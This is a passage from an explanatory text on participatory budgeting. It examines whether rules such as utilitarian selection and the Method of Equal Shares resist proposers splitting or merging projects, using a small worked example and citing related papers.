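Suppose the town adds up how many funded projects each voter supports and picks the set with the highest total. A, B and C win with a total of 9. As a single project costing 30, they would score only 3, and D and E would win with 4. A proposer could therefore gain by splitting a large project into small ones.

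The version of Equal Shares that counts projects has the same weakness. Each voter gets a third of the budget, or 13.3, and the rule first buys A, B and C, which cost each supporter 3.3 per project. After the merger, the combined project costs each supporter 10, while D costs each of its supporters 9.5. The rule therefore buys D first, which leaves the three voters with a total of 21, too little for the merged project.

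If the rules instead measure each voter's benefit by the cost of the funded projects they support, the merged project wins under both. It scores 90, against 76 for D and E together, and Equal Shares funds it first. But measuring benefit by cost can put split projects at a disadvantage. Faliszewski and Talmon describe a rule that repeatedly funds the project with the highest cost multiplied by number of supporters. Splitting a project lowers this figure for each part, so all the parts may lose to a rival the size of the original project.

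A later work, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, reports several mistakes in the original proofs of these results and lists as unknown whether Equal Shares passes either test. But the three-voter example shows that the version of Equal Shares that counts projects fails the merging test. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) proves that a rule passes both tests if it maximises the funded spending that the worst-off voter supports. Splitting or merging projects with the same supporters doesn't change how much of the funded spending each voter supports.

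Equal Shares can also use reported stakes. In the version Skowron (2026) describes in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, supporters pay for a project in proportion to how much they value it, as long as they have enough money left. If splitting a project divides its cost and its value to each supporter by the same number, the price per unit of value stays the same. This removes the simplest reason to split or merge projects, but it depends on voters reporting their stakes honestly.

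The common rule of funding the most popular projects first also passes both tests, apart from problems with ties. Under this rule, each part of a split project keeps all the project's supporters. A vote budget removes that protection so that votes can measure how much people care.
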